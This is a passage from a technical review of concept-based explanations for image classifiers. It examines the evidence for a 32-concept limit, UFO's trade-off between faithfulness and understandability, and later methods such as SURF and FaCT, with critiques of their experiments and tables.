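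The abstract calls this "a much stricter upper bound of 32 concepts or less", beyond which explanations become much less practically useful. The study did not test that claim, since nobody did the recognition task with more than 32 concepts. Accuracy was flat between 8 and 32. The boundary falls at 32 partly because the next option was 64, and the same votes could support a limit of 16, since about three quarters of the participants chose 16 or fewer. The appendix contains better evidence of strain. The 32-concept group had 50 participants who saw five photographs each, instead of 25 who saw ten, because the full session was "too long and overwhelming".

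Later researchers have mostly accepted the number. The group itself used 16 or 32 concepts in UFO. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) treats 32 as a strict upper bound and describes eight as the best number for human accuracy, although accuracy was less than two points higher with eight concepts than with longer lists. Short lists are becoming easier to achieve. Models built with the *ANYBOTTLE* method needed 27 or fewer concepts to reach 90 percent of their full accuracy on three datasets, but 135 on a skin lesion dataset.

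*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) describes studies in which experts and lay people generally rated the model's outputs as easy to understand. The studies still found signs of a mismatch between how the people and the model reached decisions. The high ratings are compatible with the modest accuracy in the Mechanical Turk study because they measure how well people felt they understood the outputs.

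### The recommendations, and correlation versus cause

Ramaswamy and colleagues make three recommendations: choose a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data, use only concepts that are easier to learn than the classes, and show users fewer than 32 concepts. They admit that only the last is easy to follow, because few large image collections have concept labels, and they call for more such collections. Better collections would help, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that probes can find only concepts that someone has already defined and labeled.

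Applied literally, the second recommendation would remove all five of IBD's top concepts for "bathroom" and all five for "kitchen". For "indoor store" it would keep only "shanties", which is very easy to learn (72.5) but unlikely to be found in a shop. It would be more sensible to require a minimum level of learnability, measured with enough examples and on the explained model's own features.

Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that they tested each method in only one setting: scenes for NetDissect, TCAV and IBD, and birds for the bottleneck model. They also acknowledge that the participants knew little about machine learning; developers debugging a model might accept longer explanations. They expect expertise to make no difference to recognising concepts, which is plausible for chairs and lamps but much less so for beak shapes.

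The researchers' most important concession is that the methods readily use hard-to-learn concepts when these are available, and so may sometimes pick up correlations rather than causes. The dog in the corn field is an example. As with the sky in the bedroom, nobody tested whether removing it would change the prediction. The researchers mention Fong's earlier work on masks as closer to a causal method, since it measures how the output changes when part of the image is hidden, but masks explain only one image at a time. For whole classes, the researchers suggest using generative models to produce pairs of images with and without a concept, then comparing the model's predictions.

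Models with built-in concepts can also have this problem. In *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, Sinha and Zhang (2025) describe experiments in which bottleneck models still gave values for a concept after researchers covered the part of the image that contained it. These experiments support *Overlooked Factors* only indirectly, because that paper mainly concerns explanations of classifiers that are already trained. They do suggest that labelling concepts during training is not enough to make a network base its concept predictions on the right part of the image.

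## UFO: trading faithfulness against understandability

When ELUDE and IBD explain the same classifier with different concepts, one of them may be wrong, or they may be solving different problems. UFO (Understandability and Faithfulness Objectives) is the Princeton group's attempt to define those problems. Ramaswamy and colleagues define several versions of understandability and faithfulness, fit an explanation for each workable combination, and compare the results on one model.

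### One objective with adjustable parts

The explained model turns an image into features, *f*(*x*), and its last part, *g*, turns the features into class scores. UFO puts two functions in place of *g*. The first, *h*_conc, maps the features to concept values, and the second, *h*_pred, maps the concept values to class scores. Both are linear in the experiments. Training minimizes

λ₁*L*_mimic + λ₂*L*_align

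*L*_mimic measures how far the explanation's output is from the model's. *L*_align measures how far the concept values are from the human labels, so it is low when the value for "bed" is high on images with beds and low on the rest. The two λs set how much weight each loss gets.

A further penalty limits the total number of concepts used across all classes to *K*. The coefficients of *h*_pred form a table with one column per concept, and the penalty is the sum of the squared coefficients in all but the *K* largest columns. Its weight grows during training until the smaller columns reach zero. ELUDE's penalty reduces the number of concepts used for each class, but the total across classes can still be large. Ramaswamy and colleagues set *K* to 16 for two classes and 32 for more than two, based on their earlier study of how many concepts people can handle.

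UFO defines three levels of faithfulness. The strictest requires the explanation to match all the model's scores on every possible image, which is intractable for a general *g*, so the experiments leave it out. The next requires it to match all the scores only on the probe images. The researchers recommend this level for developers, who can diagnose more from the full set of scores. The loosest requires it to match only the model's predicted class, which they consider enough for end users who want to know how the model reached a particular answer.

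Understandability depends on whether the explanation encodes concepts as real numbers, probabilities or yes/no values. Ramaswamy and colleagues rank yes/no values as the easiest to understand and real numbers as the hardest. They suggest that AI experts may be comfortable with probabilities, while lay users may prefer a yes or no.

To see what each encoding discards, suppose two photographs score 2 and 5 for "bed". The sigmoid function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, turns these scores into probabilities of 0.88 and 0.99. As yes/no values, both are 1. If the coefficient of "bed" is 1.5, the second photograph's score for "bedroom" is 4.5 higher with real numbers, 0.17 higher with probabilities and no higher with yes/no values.

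The yes/no setting also takes its values from human labels, as the Baseline does, instead of rounding the scores that *h*_conc computes from the model's features. A bed under a pile of coats is labeled 1 even if the network fails to detect it. Comparing yes/no values with real numbers therefore changes both the precision of the values and their source. Rounding the computed scores to 0 or 1 would have separated the two effects.

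### Testing the trade-off

Ramaswamy and colleagues reused ELUDE's classifier, probe dataset and two groupings of scenes (indoor against outdoor, and 16 groups). They added a third task, explaining the 20 most common individual scenes in the probe dataset. They started from the 309 concepts found in at least 20 training images and dropped any that correlated strongly with one already chosen. The table gives the average distance between the explanation's output and the model's for the first two tasks, so lower is better.

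| Concept values | 2 classes, fitted to all scores | 2 classes, fitted to class only | 16 classes, fitted to all scores | 16 classes, fitted to class only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 4.20 | 7.13 | 2.95 | 12.59 |
| Probabilities | 6.79 | 5.00 | 2.54 | 7.81 |
| Real numbers | 0.93 | 15.08 | 1.26 | 9.81 |

These numbers must be distances between raw scores, since two sets of probabilities can be at most √2 (about 1.41) apart. The paper, however, describes them as distances between distributions.

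Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that more understandable explanations are less faithful. This predicts that explanations using real numbers will be closest to the model, followed by probabilities and then yes/no values, but only one of the table's four columns has that order. Among explanations fitted to all scores, real numbers are closest in every task, including the 20 scenes (2.20, compared with 4.12 for yes/no values), but probabilities do worst with two classes. Among explanations fitted to the class only, probabilities are closest with both two and 16 classes, and real numbers are furthest from the model with two.

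The class-only columns are a poor test anyway. Their training loss rewards a high probability for the predicted class and keeps falling as the gap between that class and the others widens, so an explanation can pick the right class every time and still be far from the model's scores. The share explained would be a fairer measure. The paper mentions it in the set-up but reports only distances in the results table.

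With two classes and probabilities, the explanation fitted to all scores is further from the model (6.79) than the one fitted only to the class (5.00), even though only the first was trained to reduce this distance. Training probably missed a better solution, so differences of a point or two may not mean much.

The most consistent result is that real numbers do better when fitting all scores, but this partly follows from the setup. Here *g* is the network's final linear layer, and the explanation has to reproduce 2, 16 or 20 scores. With *K* at 16 or 32, there are always at least as many concept values as scores, so two linear functions could copy the layer exactly, whatever the concepts were called. Only *L*_align ties the values to their names, and Ramaswamy and colleagues chose its weight by how well the explanation matched the model, not by how well the values detected the concepts.

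In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers with the same structure, from features to concept values to classes, and replaced the concept directions with random ones. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the random directions did about as well as the same number of real concepts.

In another test, with synthetic coloured shapes, they learned the concept directions from visually unrelated images. The final classifier was still perfectly accurate. When they replaced it with the correct rule for mapping concepts to classes, accuracy fell to 21 percent, because the concept values did not match their names. UFO has no such check. Repeating the fit with shuffled concept labels would have shown how much the close match of 0.93 depends on the concepts.

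The understandability side of the trade-off is true by definition, since nobody rated or used these explanations. A yes or no is plausibly easier to follow than a probability, but a yes/no explanation still has coefficients, which baffled several of the birders in the group's interviews. UFO isn't the only method whose understandability went untested. *Towards Human Understandable Multi Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025) criticises MCD, a method that finds its own concepts, for demonstrating superior faithfulness without quantitatively testing understandability.

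### Different settings, different concepts

With yes/no values, if the explanation has to match all scores, the three largest coefficients for "bedroom" belong to bed, building and pillow, and building counts against "bedroom". If it has to match only the class, the three largest belong to cap, buffet and saucepan. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend the second version for lay people, but few lay people would recognise a bedroom from that list.

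The loss is a likely cause. If no bedroom in the training images contains a saucepan, the fit improves slightly each time the coefficient of "saucepan" becomes more negative, and the group penalty does not limit the coefficients of the concepts it keeps. A rare concept can then get a huge coefficient even though it affects very few images.

To measure the disagreement, Ramaswamy and colleagues took the ten most important concepts for each class and compared all six explanations in pairs. The median overlap was two concepts for the indoor-versus-outdoor task and one for the other tasks. Two random lists of ten from a pool of 100 would share one concept on average, so the observed overlap could be close to chance, depending on how many concepts remained after pruning.

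Pruning explains some of the disagreement. Human labels and learned scores gave very different correlations between concepts, so the researchers pruned the list separately for each encoding, and the available concepts differed as a result. "Bed" appears several times in the paper's yes/no lists but never in its other lists, which is consistent with pruning having removed it there. Pruning can't explain the difference between the two bedroom lists above, however, because both use yes/no values.

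Yes/no explanations also tend to use concepts that are more frequent, larger and easier to learn. Frequency matters because the yes/no label for a rare concept is the same for almost every image. A concept present in half the images carries one bit of information per image, while one present in 1 percent carries 0.08 bits. A learned score varies across all images, so the score for "telephone booth" can help distinguish scenes that have no telephone booths. For "downtown", the explanation fitted to all scores uses building, wall and sky when concepts have yes/no values, and telephone booth, footbridge and backpack when they have probabilities.

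Size and learnability probably depend partly on frequency, since common things such as walls and sky fill much of the picture, and large things are easier for a network to detect. Ramaswamy and colleagues add that learned scores may carry hidden information, which would favour concepts that are hard to learn. If so, a score labelled "footbridge" may have little to do with footbridges.

### Earlier methods as special cases

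UFO also describes the older methods in the same terms. NetDissect, Net2Vec and TCAV only align features with concepts, without reproducing the output, so λ₁ is zero. IBD matches all scores using probabilities. Concept bottleneck models match all scores using real numbers, with no limit on the number of concepts. ELUDE matches only the class, using yes/no labels, so λ₂ is zero.

This description predicts NetDissect's output well. Ramaswamy and colleagues took the ten units that NetDissect labels most confidently and used their own alignment score to find the best concept for each. The best concept matched NetDissect's label for eight units, and NetDissect's label ranked second for the other two. These are the easiest units, though, so agreement might be lower for the rest.

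The UFO paper compares UFO with ELUDE on the 16 scene groups, limiting UFO to eight concepts per class. The two methods' concept lists overlap more for classes that are common in ADE20k, so the similarity depends on having enough examples.

UFO and IBD have nearly the same objective on paper but produce almost entirely different explanations. The paper lists both methods' concepts for 20 scenes, and the only entry they share for the same scene is "television", for an outdoor parking garage. For "bedroom", IBD's concepts include headboard, pillow and eiderdown, while UFO's include grandstand, coffee maker and ladder. "Coffee maker" appears in UFO's lists for 11 of the 20 scenes, including highways and skyscrapers. Ramaswamy and colleagues attribute the difference to IBD's ban on negative coefficients. IBD also chooses concepts separately for each class, which may contribute, and UFO's pruning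 may have removed some of the obvious candidates.

### Later work on the same tension

*Transparent Trade-Offs Between Properties of Explanations* shares UFO's aim of letting people control the balance between faithfulness and other properties, such as low complexity. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, a paper published at CVPR 2026, address the prior problem of how to measure faithfulness. They study methods that find their own concept directions and give each one an importance for each class. Their measure, SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness), predicts the score of class *i* as

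*ŷ*ᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ*p*ᵢₖ(*x*)

where *p*ᵢₖ(*x*) is the image's value for the class's concept *k* and αᵢₖ is that concept's importance. The formula is deliberately simple, because it stands for the calculation a reader would have to do mentally. It has no trainable parameters, so a good match cannot come from extra fitting. SURF then compares the predictions with the model's output over all classes, both as raw scores and as probabilities. The probability error is 0 for identical outputs and 1 for completely different ones.

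Kumar and Ahuja tested the measure on a perfect explanation, one with random importances, and one with both random importances and random directions. The probability error rose from 0 to 0.862 and then to 0.883. An older measure, which trains a small network with a million parameters to connect the concepts to the output, failed this check. With that measure, the fully random explanation matched the model's class 97.6 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the perfect one.

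Even under SURF, the explanation with random importances gave the right class for 97.5 percent of images, despite its error of 0.862. Agreement on the top class can therefore hide large errors elsewhere, which is a reason for caution about UFO's class-only level and ELUDE's share explained. Some of the error may come from scale, because SURF has no factor to correct scores that are all too small.

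Kumar and Ahuja then compared seven methods, each with five concepts per class, on a classifier for 101 kinds of object. A sparse autoencoder had the lowest probability error, 0.195. Another method matched the classifier's predicted class 99.7 percent of the time but had an error of 0.384. Only two methods improved steadily with more concepts.

These results support UFO's claim that simple explanations lose faithfulness, and the random-concept check is a control that UFO lacks. But SURF applies only to the final layer and does not measure understandability. The "perfect" explanation in the test is the final layer itself, with one direction per class, which reproduces every score but would teach a reader nothing.

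*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) avoids the approximation by changing the model. It starts from a B-cos network, whose computation reduces to a weighted sum with weights that depend on the image. It adds a sparse autoencoder inside the network and uses the autoencoder's outputs as the concepts. The later layers receive only what these concepts can reconstruct. Each class score is therefore exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions. In one school bus example, the colour yellow contributes 4.3 percent of the score. Accuracy on ImageNet was less than 3 percent below that of the original B-cos networks.

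FaCT thus avoids UFO's trade-off in the narrow sense, as bottleneck models do, because there is no gap between explanation and model to minimize. But it still trades accuracy against simplicity, since accuracy rises when more concepts can be active in each image, which makes the explanation longer. The concepts, 8,192 or 16,384 per layer, also have no names. In a study, 38 volunteers rated them as much more interpretable than the B-cos network's own channels, but some concepts still got low scores. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful explanation need not have interpretable concepts. When they used an automatic tool to name a few of the concepts, it labeled one that they describe as limbs "flexible".

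Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, try to name a classifier's concepts without altering the classifier. A language model proposes concepts for each class, and CLIP, a model that matches images with text, maps where each one appears. The method keeps these maps fixed and learns the directions that best reconstruct the classifier's features from them. Akash and colleagues report that inserting or deleting the concepts affects the classifier's decisions. Kumar and Ahuja consider deletion tests unreliable, because setting one concept to zero can disturb others or produce features unlike those of real images. If they are right, the insertion and deletion results do not settle whether the named concepts are faithful to the classifier.
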